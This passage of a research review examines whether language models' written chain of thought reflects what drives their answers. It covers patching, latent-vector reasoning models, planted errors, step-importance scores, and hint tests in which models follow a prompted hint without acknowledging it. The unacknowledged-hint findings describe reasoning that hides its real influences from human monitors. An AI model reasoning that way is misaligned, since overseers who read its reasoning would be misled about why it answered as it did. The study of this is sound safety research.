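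A better control would take the state from a different question. An experimenter could have the model solve the 50-dollar version of Ann's problem in writing, then copy a state from that solution into a run that must answer the 20-dollar version directly. If the model replies 38, the state carried the other problem's result, but if it reasons step by step and reaches 8, the state carried a way of working through the problem. This study used the same question in both runs, so both explanations predict 8. Requiring the answer immediately after the patch would also help, because it would keep the model from reasoning again first.

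Dura and colleagues came close to combining these controls in their experiment with attention heads. They scored only the first token of the answer, which left no room for new reasoning. Head outputs from a different question helped, but less than those from the same question, so the heads probably carry both problem-specific information and something more general. Some of the problem-specific information may just be numbers the model had already written in its reasoning. The result is only a first indication because the experiment used such a small model and so few problems.

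### Directions specific to each question

In the follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the test to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about everyday knowledge. In the three late layers they tested, 17% of Llama's reasoning states and 28% of Qwen's produced the right answer when patched in.

For each question, they averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones:

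*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5 *c*⁻

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along *d*, without changing its length, and let the model continue. For comparison, they tried the failed average alone, and the average of the *d* vectors for all the questions in a task.

| Intervention on the direct run | Llama accuracy (%) | Qwen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 52 |
| The question's own direction *d* | 85 | 86 |
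| Average of the question's failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Average direction for the whole task | 46 | 50 |
| (Ordinary written reasoning) | 69 | 77 |

The average direction for the task didn't help, even on the questions used to compute it. It should have helped if the patches supplied only a general instruction to reason, so this is evidence that they also carry question-specific content, at least in late layers.

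However, the method uses the correct answers to pick out the successful states. On a yes/no question whose answer is "yes", the successful states are the ones that make the model output "yes". Their average may therefore push the model towards "yes" even if none of the states contains reasoning. The 9% accuracy with failed states fits this explanation, since random guessing would do much better on the tasks with only two options. Many of the answers were also very short, with Llama generating an average of three tokens on a task that asks whether a logical expression is true or false.

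This explanation works less well for GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. There, the rotated Llama wrote out brief calculations, averaging 39 tokens instead of 179, and about matched its accuracy with ordinary reasoning. But these calculations again gave the model a chance to work in writing. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but this brought no improvement. So far, they can find a helpful direction only after generating the reasoning and checking the patches against the right answer.

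### Swapping features instead of whole states

Copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, so it can't isolate the part that helps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to split the state into separate parts. Its encoder turns a hidden state **x** into a longer list of numbers **h**, called features, and its decoder rebuilds **x** from that list. Training minimizes

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in **h**)

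The second term penalizes active features, so most features are zero for any given state. Researchers hope this makes each feature represent one recognizable thing, since a single number in the original state usually responds to several unrelated things.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used these features to compare two prompts for the same GSM8K problem, one with three worked examples solved step by step and one with only the problem. In the problem-only run, they replaced some of the features with their values from the run with worked examples, decoded the result and passed it through the remaining layers. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer.

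In Pythia-2.8B, swapping two features raised the answer's log-probability by about 2.5 or 3.2, depending on the size of the autoencoder, which makes the answer roughly 12 or 25 times as probable. With more features, the gain settled at about 1.8 or 2.4. In Pythia-70M, swapping features lowered the log-probability by up to about 8 with the smaller autoencoder and 3 with the larger. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model must be large enough before step-by-step prompting produces useful internal features. They tested only two models, so they can't say where such a threshold might lie.

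The experiment is also weaker evidence about written reasoning than the paper's title suggests. The researchers took the states from the prompt's last token, at layer 2, before the model had written anything, so the swap transferred an effect of the worked examples. That could be another case of switching on a way of working, and we learn little from it about what a model stores while it reasons.

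Swapping random features often helped the larger model more than swapping the features that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But if most features are zero in both runs, swapping a few at random should usually do nothing. The gain might instead come from passing the state through the autoencoder, which never rebuilds it perfectly. Decoding the state without swapping any features would test this. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Nothing makes two separately trained autoencoders number their features the same way, so if the swap combined them, it may have mixed unrelated features.

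### Models that reason without text

Some models do their intermediate work in vectors and write no reasoning. COCONUT, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. CODI, introduced in 2025, trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to produce a fixed number of vectors in its place. The training pushes the model's hidden state just before the answer in the vector mode towards its state in the written mode. Without text to edit, researchers can only intervene on the vectors to test whether the answer depends on them.

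Some results suggest that the vectors do very little. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use COCONUT and swapped the vectors between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, and the models changed 8–23% of their answers. When models that wrote their reasoning received the text from another question, accuracy fell by 19–50 points and they changed 53–75% of their answers. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Replacing their reasoning vectors with noise, or using the same vector everywhere, usually made almost no difference.

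Zhang and colleagues conclude that COCONUT's vectors are placeholders, but the choice of task may explain much of the result. They trained the models on synthetic logic problems, while many MMLU questions require facts that a model can recall without intermediate steps. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because text from another question may contain a conclusion that the model then follows.

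They found that models trained this way also readily learn shortcuts. In one test, option C was correct for about 75% of the training questions. After this training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same biased questions with written reasoning throughout, so we can't tell how much of the bias toward C comes from COCONUT.

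Models depend more on the vectors for arithmetic than for commonsense questions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied COCONUT and CODI models that use six vectors. Setting one vector to zero changed 10–20% or more of the answers in several GSM8K tests, but mostly less than 10% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Fewer answers changed in models built on stronger base models. These figures may understate the total dependence, because the other five vectors remained in place.

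Li and colleagues also stopped the models after each vector and made them answer. On CommonsenseQA, most of the questions the models could solve were solved within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept rising until the sixth step. But they counted a question as solved from the first step that gave the right answer, even if later steps gave a wrong one. So the count can never fall, and six chances to guess would raise it somewhat even if the later vectors did nothing.

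Another of their tests traced how changing one step affected later ones. In models that wrote their reasoning, the strongest effect was usually on the next step. In the vector models, it was often on a step further ahead, sometimes the last one. The order of the vectors therefore doesn't reliably match the order of the computation.

The clearest test of sufficiency comes from Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*. They trained a small CODI model, with three layers, on a task in which each number updates a running result:

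*s*₁ = *x*₁  and  *s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. Then 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, so the answer is 92 mod 50 = 42.

They changed one input and patched in states from the original run. Both runs reasoned in vectors and differed in only one number, so patching could not have restored the answer by switching the model into a different way of working. When they changed the second input, a patch at the marker before the vectors restored the right answer in every case. Patches at the first and second vectors restored it in up to about 80% and 70% of cases, respectively, and patches at later vectors never did. When they changed the third input, patching the vectors didn't help, but patching the answer position did. So the vectors carried the intermediate result, while the third input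 affected the answer directly.

The intermediate result was readable at all six vectors, including the later ones where patching failed. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any of the vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Allowing attention to just one of the first four vectors restored most of the lost accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore held usable copies of the result. Patching them alone had no effect, probably because the earlier vectors still carried the wrong value.

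On problems with four or more updates, the model did not seem to work through every step. Even with 31 updates, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable in the vectors. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50, so multiplying by them discards information. Multiplying by 25, for instance, preserves only whether the previous result was odd or even. The model can therefore often find the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones.

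With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no multiplication discarded information, so the answer depended on the whole sequence. Accuracy then fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable in the vectors.

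## Single reasoning steps: what edits and hidden states each show

A long chain of thought may contain a few steps that determine the answer and many that have no effect on it. Cutting or replacing large parts of the chain doesn't show which steps affect the answer, yet people who monitor a model read individual sentences. Several studies have therefore altered or scored one step at a time.

### Planting an error and making the model continue

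In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in three or more written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted verbal errors, such as confidently stating a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion.

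In one example, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, but the altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. Jia and Mu sorted the continuations into three types:

- **Silent bypass:** the model says that she has 8 apples and doesn't mention the error.
- **Self-correction:** the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and answers 8.
- **Error propagation:** the model answers 12.

For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

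| Questions | Accuracy without edits (%) | Error propagation (%) | Self-correction (%) | Silent bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |

The model followed planted errors more often on questions that were harder for it. The same was true within MMLU, where every question has the same format and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error. Propagation there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". On all three sets, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%).

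On BBH, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed only 16.8% of the errors, although its accuracy was just 20.2%. Jia and Mu suggest that it had learned to check its work through training on reasoning.

### Separating difficulty from the kind of error

GSM8K was both the easiest dataset and the only one with numerical errors, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations of dataset and error type on Gemma. The table shows how often the errors propagated.

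| Kind of error | GSM8K (%) | Multi-step arithmetic from BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Verbal | 6.5 | 18.6 |

The kind of error made little difference on GSM8K. For numerical errors, propagation was sixteen times as high on the harder task. In a regression Jia and Mu fitted to 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

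The table doesn't support such a lopsided split. On the harder task, switching from verbal to numerical errors raised propagation by 46 percentage points. The regression also treated multi-step arithmetic as the most difficult of four levels, although verbal errors propagated less than half as often there as in BBH as a whole. The 98.8% is a share of the variation the regression explained, which may be a small part of the total. The comparison between MMLU subjects is better evidence that difficulty matters, and Jia and Mu call it their cleanest.

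Some of the effect could come from answers that were right by chance. A model near the limit of its ability will guess some hard questions correctly, and almost any disturbance might then change its answer. However, continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted wording than those that bypassed the error, which suggests that the model was often following the error. One could measure how many answers change anyway by rewording the same steps without adding an error.

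### What an ignored error can mean

The split between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the propagation rate. Another language model, Claude Haiku, assigned most of these labels. Jia and Mu relabelled the continuations that had not propagated the error, using four versions of the instructions, and the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

In one borderline case, the altered step claimed that "not(True)" is true. The model treated the expression as false without comment and got the right answer. Under the main instructions, this counted as self-correction, but two human annotators labelled it as bypass. Across 500 continuations, the annotators agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but their agreed labels matched the study's only 76.0% of the time. Most mismatches were silent recoveries that had been labelled as self-corrections in the study.

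The annotators also found that automatic scoring had marked some correct BBH answers as wrong. By their labels, error propagation in a random sample was 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH, compared with 44% on BBH by the study's own labels. The trend remains but is less steep.

Even when everyone agrees on a label, it doesn't show what happened inside the model. In the example of Ann's pens, a model that still answers 8 after the edit may have recalculated the sum from the question, which is the only full bypass of the written step. It may instead have used a correct result already stored at the edited sentence, in which case the answer depends on the hidden states there. Or it may have processed the written step, noticed that 15 was wrong, and silently used 12. The text edit can't distinguish these cases because the model answers 8 in all three.

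Varying the size of the error helps a little in showing whether a model processed it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) raised a number in a maths solution by either 1 or 101. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often from the larger error, and for Claude and Llama most of the extra recoveries were silent. A model that skipped the altered number would recover equally often from either error, so at least some of these silent recoveries involved processing the error. Jia and Mu found almost no effect of size, but their largest change only slightly more than doubled the number.

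Yee and colleagues also varied how easily GPT-4 could find the correct number. It recovered most often when that number had appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. A high recovery rate may therefore show only that the text contained another copy of the correct number.

Silent repair may be uncommon when nobody has planted an error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for mistakes that models made themselves and then fixed without comment. The search found none, except where the model had probably seen the question in training.

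Hidden states can also show whether an error affected the model's processing even when it didn't change the answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen 3-4B's reasoning as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. They tracked how closely the hidden states aligned with a direction that separates safe from unsafe requests. The inserted step shifted this alignment for many steps in cases where reasoning errors changed the model's decision, but only slightly and briefly in the other cases. The brief shift is consistent with the model processing the error and then discarding it, though a shift along one direction can't show whether the model also repaired it.

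### Editing and patching the same step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two kinds of intervention on the same steps. They gave models lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that required following two to six facts in a row and writing down each intermediate name. For each step, they prepared a second version of the list in which that step led to another name and therefore to a different, known answer. They then either edited the name in the reasoning or left the text alone and patched in the hidden states from the second version.

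For Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Patching hidden states at layer 8 of 36 did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for a control patch at random positions. Among matched cases, only the edit produced the predicted answer in 111, and only the patch did in 14. The gap between the edit and the patch was widest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 percentage points for questions with two facts compared with 6.6 for those with six.

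Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on the written steps. But the patch may understate this dependence, because the original name remained in the text and later positions could still attend to it in the first eight layers. A text edit removes the name everywhere. Both interventions also changed which name the hidden states encoded, so the experiment shows that the answer usually depends on the stated name, but not whether the hidden states contain information beyond the words.

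### Predicting the outcome without controlling it

Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's hidden states just before, at and just after the altered step. The best probe for bypass was 79.4% accurate, about 12 percentage points better than always guessing the more common label. The best probe for error propagation was 86.2% accurate, and the best one for all three types was 75.3% accurate.

An earlier version scored 99.9% on the three types, but its labels came partly from a search for words such as "wait" and "actually", some of which appeared in the planted errors themselves. The labels therefore partly reflected the kind of error, which a probe can easily detect. With corrected labels, the same method scored 75.0%.

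Jia and Mu tested whether the direction a probe had learned affects the model's behaviour. They steered the model by adding multiples of that direction to its hidden states as it generated text. Over 11,556 generations, steering along the direction for error propagation had no clear effect, and random directions gave much the same results. Steering along eight directions together had more effect, but at the strongest setting it still changed only 14 of 57 propagation cases.

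As with Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, the signal may simply be the model's uncertainty, since uncertain models probably follow errors more often. Changing that signal would not necessarily stop the model from copying a wrong number into its next step. The steering may also have been too weak, since a large push in a random direction would probably do some damage.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap. Their probe used the hidden states after the first reasoning step to predict whether a solution would end in a wrong answer, and reached an AUC of 0.79. A classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59. They conclude that models detect errors without revealing them in the text. However, the hidden states also encode the question, including clues to its difficulty, while the classifier used only word frequencies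 from a single step.

Steering against the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. They rely most on an experiment that mixed in hidden states from a correct solution. An equal blend reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero. Because the patch destroyed the model's output, this result can't show whether the signal has a causal role.

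### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score every step in a chain by its effect on the model's confidence. They stop the chain right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model then assigns to the answer it gave after its full reasoning. They repeat this with the step's numbers shifted by 1 to 3, or with the step deleted if it contains no numbers. Then they make the same comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered.

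Let P(c, x) be the probability of the model's final answer. The context c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and x does the same for the step being scored. The True Thinking Score (TTS) is

TTS = ½ × ( |P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)| + |P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)| )

The first difference measures whether the step is needed when the rest of the reasoning is sound, and the second measures whether the step can support the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. Suppose a model checks a result it has already derived. Altering the check lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. The first difference alone would miss the step's influence, because the model can also reach the answer from the earlier steps.

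Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Decorative and influential steps were mixed throughout the chains, and most of the decorative ones were calculations.

A useful step can have a very low score. At the start of a long solution, the model may give the eventual answer almost no probability whether or not the step is correct. A definition that every later step relies on could then score close to zero. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that measuring effects only on the final answer misses a step's effects on other steps.

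The scores identify steps that matter. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano on shortened chains, its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average output fell from 732 tokens to 488. They call this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one-third.

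### Steering a model to use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls whether the model uses a step. They averaged the states at the ends of steps that scored 0.9 or more, then subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. Adding this vector to a step's hidden states should make the model use the step, and subtracting it should make the model ignore the step.

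They tried this on altered steps. When the model had ignored the error and answered correctly, adding the vector counted as a success if it made the answer wrong. When the error had misled the model, subtracting the vector counted as a success if it restored the right answer. The table gives success rates on MATH at the best layer, using a vector derived from another set of problems.

| Model | Using an ignored error: vector, random vector (%) | Ignoring a misleading error: vector, random vector (%) |
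|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 49.8, 2.0 | 69.2, 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 14.0, 5.0 | 54.2, 47.9 |
| Nemotron, 1.5 billion | 59.5, 21.5 | 56.3, 44.6 |

The results for Qwen are strong in both directions. For Llama, a random vector was almost as good at making the model ignore an error, perhaps because any disturbance weakens a misleading step. The test of whether the model used an error also counted every wrong answer as a success. Counting only the wrong answer that the altered number implies would be more convincing. Still, adding the vector nearly tripled the model's attention to the step on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by about a third, as one would expect if the vector controlled use of the step.

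This result is compatible with Jia and Mu's failure to steer their model. Jia and Mu took their steering direction from the weights of a probe trained to predict the outcome. Zhao and colleagues derived theirs from steps with a measured effect on the answer, and applied it to the step they wanted the model to use or ignore.

### Normalized Logit Difference Decay and the reasoning horizon

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether steps stop mattering after a certain point. They planted an error in one step, deleted the later steps and measured the model's confidence in the right answer. Their measure of confidence is

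LD = (logit of the right answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

where S is the typical spread of the model's logits on unaltered chains. Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) is the percentage of this margin that the error removes:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it falls to −2 instead, so that a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, NLDD is 150. If it rises to 6, NLDD is −50.

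Ye and colleagues introduced S to make models comparable, but it has no effect on the score because it divides both margins and cancels out. Any comparability comes from dividing by the clean margin.

They define the "reasoning horizon" as the step with the highest average NLDD, leaving out the first step. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and suggest that the rest contributes little and could be removed. Their own results vary more than this:

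| Task | Steps in the chain | Horizon for Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 8 | 6, 5, 6 |
| Matching brackets (Dyck-n) | 12 | 11, 11, 9 |
| Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) | 16 | 16, 16, 11 |

These positions range from 63% to 100% of the chain. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to remove. Any set of scores also has a highest point, so finding one doesn't prove that later steps are unimportant.

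Deleting the later steps makes the scores harder to interpret. The clean run contains the whole chain, while the altered run stops at the error, so a high NLDD can come from the missing steps as well as from the error. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous, since the steps before the error may have been enough to determine the answer.

On PrOntoQA, Gemma had 99% accuracy and an average NLDD of −52.5. Ye and colleagues interpret this as reasoning written after the fact, with no causal role. But changing the reasoning increased the model's margin by about half, so its confidence depended on the text, even though the full chain made it less confident in the right answer.

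On the bracket task, a probe predicted the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although the model never solved the task. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had information it failed to use. But the reasoning text stated this number at each step, so the probe may only have recovered what was already written.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

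In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance without planting errors. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's "advantage" is the change in the share of continuations that reach the original answer. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points.

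In one geometry solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and later wrote that it might have misplaced a particular point. The first remark had no effect, but the second led it to a sign error and raised the probability of its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Steps like the second made up only 1.8% of those that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on the main test problems with its extended thinking mode off.

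A step with no advantage may still be necessary. For example, a model evaluating a logical expression may have to work out one part before it can continue. If it would write that part correctly every time, doing so in a given run doesn't change the expected outcome, but replacing the part with an error might. Advantage and text edits can therefore give different results for the same step, and both results can be correct.

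Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. On the scale used to score the models' rankings, random guessing gets about 0.02, and random variation in the measurements limits even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of that limit. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with correct ones. The wrong solutions may have been easier partly because their consequential step was often the one that stated the answer.

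People did poorly on a related test. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from a model's solutions to school maths problems and recorded whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point. They showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had affected it. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

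That figure probably exaggerates how badly people misunderstand the reasoning. In one question, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence made the model start planning instead of stating the length of each sprint, but a reader looking for the source of the number 60 would have had no reason to choose it.

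## When measures of dependence contradict each other

Two tests can give opposite results for the same chain of thought, even if both work as intended, because they change different things. A test may alter the prompt, the reasoning text, the hidden states, or the model's weights. Many apparent contradictions disappear once it is clear what each test changed and what it left in place.

### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

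A hint test plants a suggested answer in the prompt and checks whether a model that switches to it acknowledges the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint, each pointing to an option the model had not chosen without the hint. The "professor" hint presented the option as a Stanford professor's opinion. The "metadata" hint gave the option in XML tags. The "black squares" hint marked it with black squares, which also marked the right answers in the worked examples. When three small models switched to the suggested answer, they failed to acknowledge the hint in about 80% or more of cases.

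Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on those unacknowledged cases. The filler-token test replaces the reasoning with "...". The unlearning test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counts the CoT as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer. The table shows the results for two of the models with the professor hint.

| Model and questions | Hint not acknowledged (%) | Of these, faithful by filler test (%) | Faithful by unlearning, where applicable (%) |
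|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC-Easy | 83 | 45 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-4B, OpenBookQA | 80 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B, StrategyQA | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 98 | 39 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenBookQA | 100 | 30 | 94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 94 | 18 | 84 |

The last two columns mostly describe different responses. The unlearning test uses the answer the model gives without written reasoning, so it applies only where that answer matches the one given with reasoning. These are nearly the same responses that fail the filler test, because their answers stay the same without the text. For Llama on StrategyQA, 56 responses failed the filler test and 56 were suitable for unlearning.

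A CoT that passes the unlearning test has therefore usually failed the filler test. The two results are compatible because the answer depends on knowledge that the text states, but not on the text itself. This resembles the fork that nostalgebraist describes, in which one computation produces both the text and the answer.

The language model gpt-oss-20b judged whether each response acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 responses by hand, and the judge's error rates imply that it identified 5 of the 16 real acknowledgements and wrongly flagged 9 other responses. Its total of 14 is close to the real 16, so the overall rate may be about right, but its labels for individual responses are unreliable. Restricting the tests to responses without any hint-related words changed the results little.

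### Crossing the hint with the reasoning

To find out how an unacknowledged hint reaches the answer, Zaman and Srivastava crossed two prompts with two pieces of reasoning, much as Paul and colleagues had done with altered questions. The plain prompt has no hint, and the plain reasoning is what the model wrote after it. The hinted reasoning is what the model wrote after the hinted prompt, without mentioning the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted option, then:

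- direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, plain reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, plain reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, hinted reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, plain reasoning)

One of their questions asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, a model wrote that the path must be complete and answered "closed". When metadata in the prompt hinted at "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and answered "open". If pasting this second argument after the prompt without the hint makes "open" more likely, the argument conveys some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

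Which effect was larger depended on the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, as expected when the prompt simply states an answer. With black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a subtle hint shapes the argument, which the model then uses to choose its answer.

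The metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, in both question sets tested. The reasoning the model wrote under the hint made the hinted option *less* likely when pasted after the plain prompt. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that such reasoning may play a "suppressive role". The reasoning may have favored another option while the model took the hinted one directly from the prompt. On StrategyQA, replacing the reasoning with "..." did not change the answer in any of the 160 cases with this hint, which fits that explanation. Alternatively, the reasoning may have made less sense without the metadata it was responding to.

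A negative indirect effect still means that the answer's probability depends on the text, but the text makes the model's answer less likely. A test that records only the size of the effect would not show that the effect is negative.

The experiment also measured the total probability of the other options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often for this total than for the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava infer that reasoning can work by suppressing alternatives. But if only the listed options had any probability, every rise in the hinted option's probability would be matched by an equal fall in the others' total, and the comparison would give the same result for both. Any difference means some probability moved to or from tokens that aren't answers, perhaps because the pasted text changed the expected format.

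As in Paul and colleagues' experiment, any influence through the hidden states alone counts as direct. Some evidence suggests that models store the hint at the reasoning tokens. Zaman and Srivastava applied the logit lens, which converts intermediate vectors into scores for possible next words, to responses that never mentioned the hint. Words such as "professor" ranked among the top five at some positions, often near the word "answer", after "however" or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that information about the hint was present at those positions, but not that the model used it there.

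### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a CoT which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To support this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would acknowledge it. For Gemma with the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses, but with the other two hints it hardly rose for most models as *k* increased. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

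The rise is weak evidence for this, because the chance of at least one acknowledgement can't fall as *k* increases. If each response independently had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 responses would be 89%. The flat curves for metadata and black squares could reflect a chance per response close to zero. Zaman and Srivastava accept that resampling cannot show, for a single question, whether the hint shaped every response or the model was only occasionally faithful.

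The distinction also offers little help to someone who needs to know about the hint. In the electrical example, a reader sees a poor argument about obstructed paths and no sign that the prompt supplied the answer. The text leaves out why the model made that argument, even if the argument reflects how the model reached its answer and editing it would change that answer. An auditor may care most about whether the model reports a known influence. A hint test measures this, and a large indirect effect doesn't make up for failing it.

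### Output shifts and gradients

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) look for measures that need no planted hint. They ask whether the reasoning contains enough information to predict the answer, whether the prompt adds more, and whether the answer depends on the reasoning. For the first question, they show the reasoning to a separate model and measure its uncertainty about the answer. They use two methods for the other questions.

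One way blocks attention. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Stopping the answer position from attending to the prompt gives a set of answer probabilities they write as *p*(A | C), and stopping it from attending to the reasoning gives *p*(A | P). They compare each with the normal probabilities:

- masked direct effect = KL( *p*(A | P, C) ‖ *p*(A | C) )
- masked necessity = KL( *p*(A | P, C) ‖ *p*(A | P) )

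Suppose the model normally gives one of two options a probability of 0.99. If blocking the reasoning lowers this to 0.5, the masked necessity is about 0.64.

The other way uses gradients, which measure how much a very small change in each input would change the result. Let *g*ₜ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the vector for token *t*. The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. Then:

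- gradient direct effect = sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt / sum over all tokens
- gradient necessity = sum of *g*ₜ over the reasoning / sum over all tokens

If the gradients sum to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's score is 0.2 and the reasoning's is 0.6.

The two direct effects treat hidden states differently. The masked measure blocks attention from the answer to the prompt, so it counts only what the answer position would get directly from the prompt. The reasoning tokens can still attend to the prompt, and their hidden states can carry information about it to the answer. A prompt token's gradient also includes its influence through those hidden states. A model that stores unwritten information about the question there could therefore have a low masked direct effect and a high gradient one.

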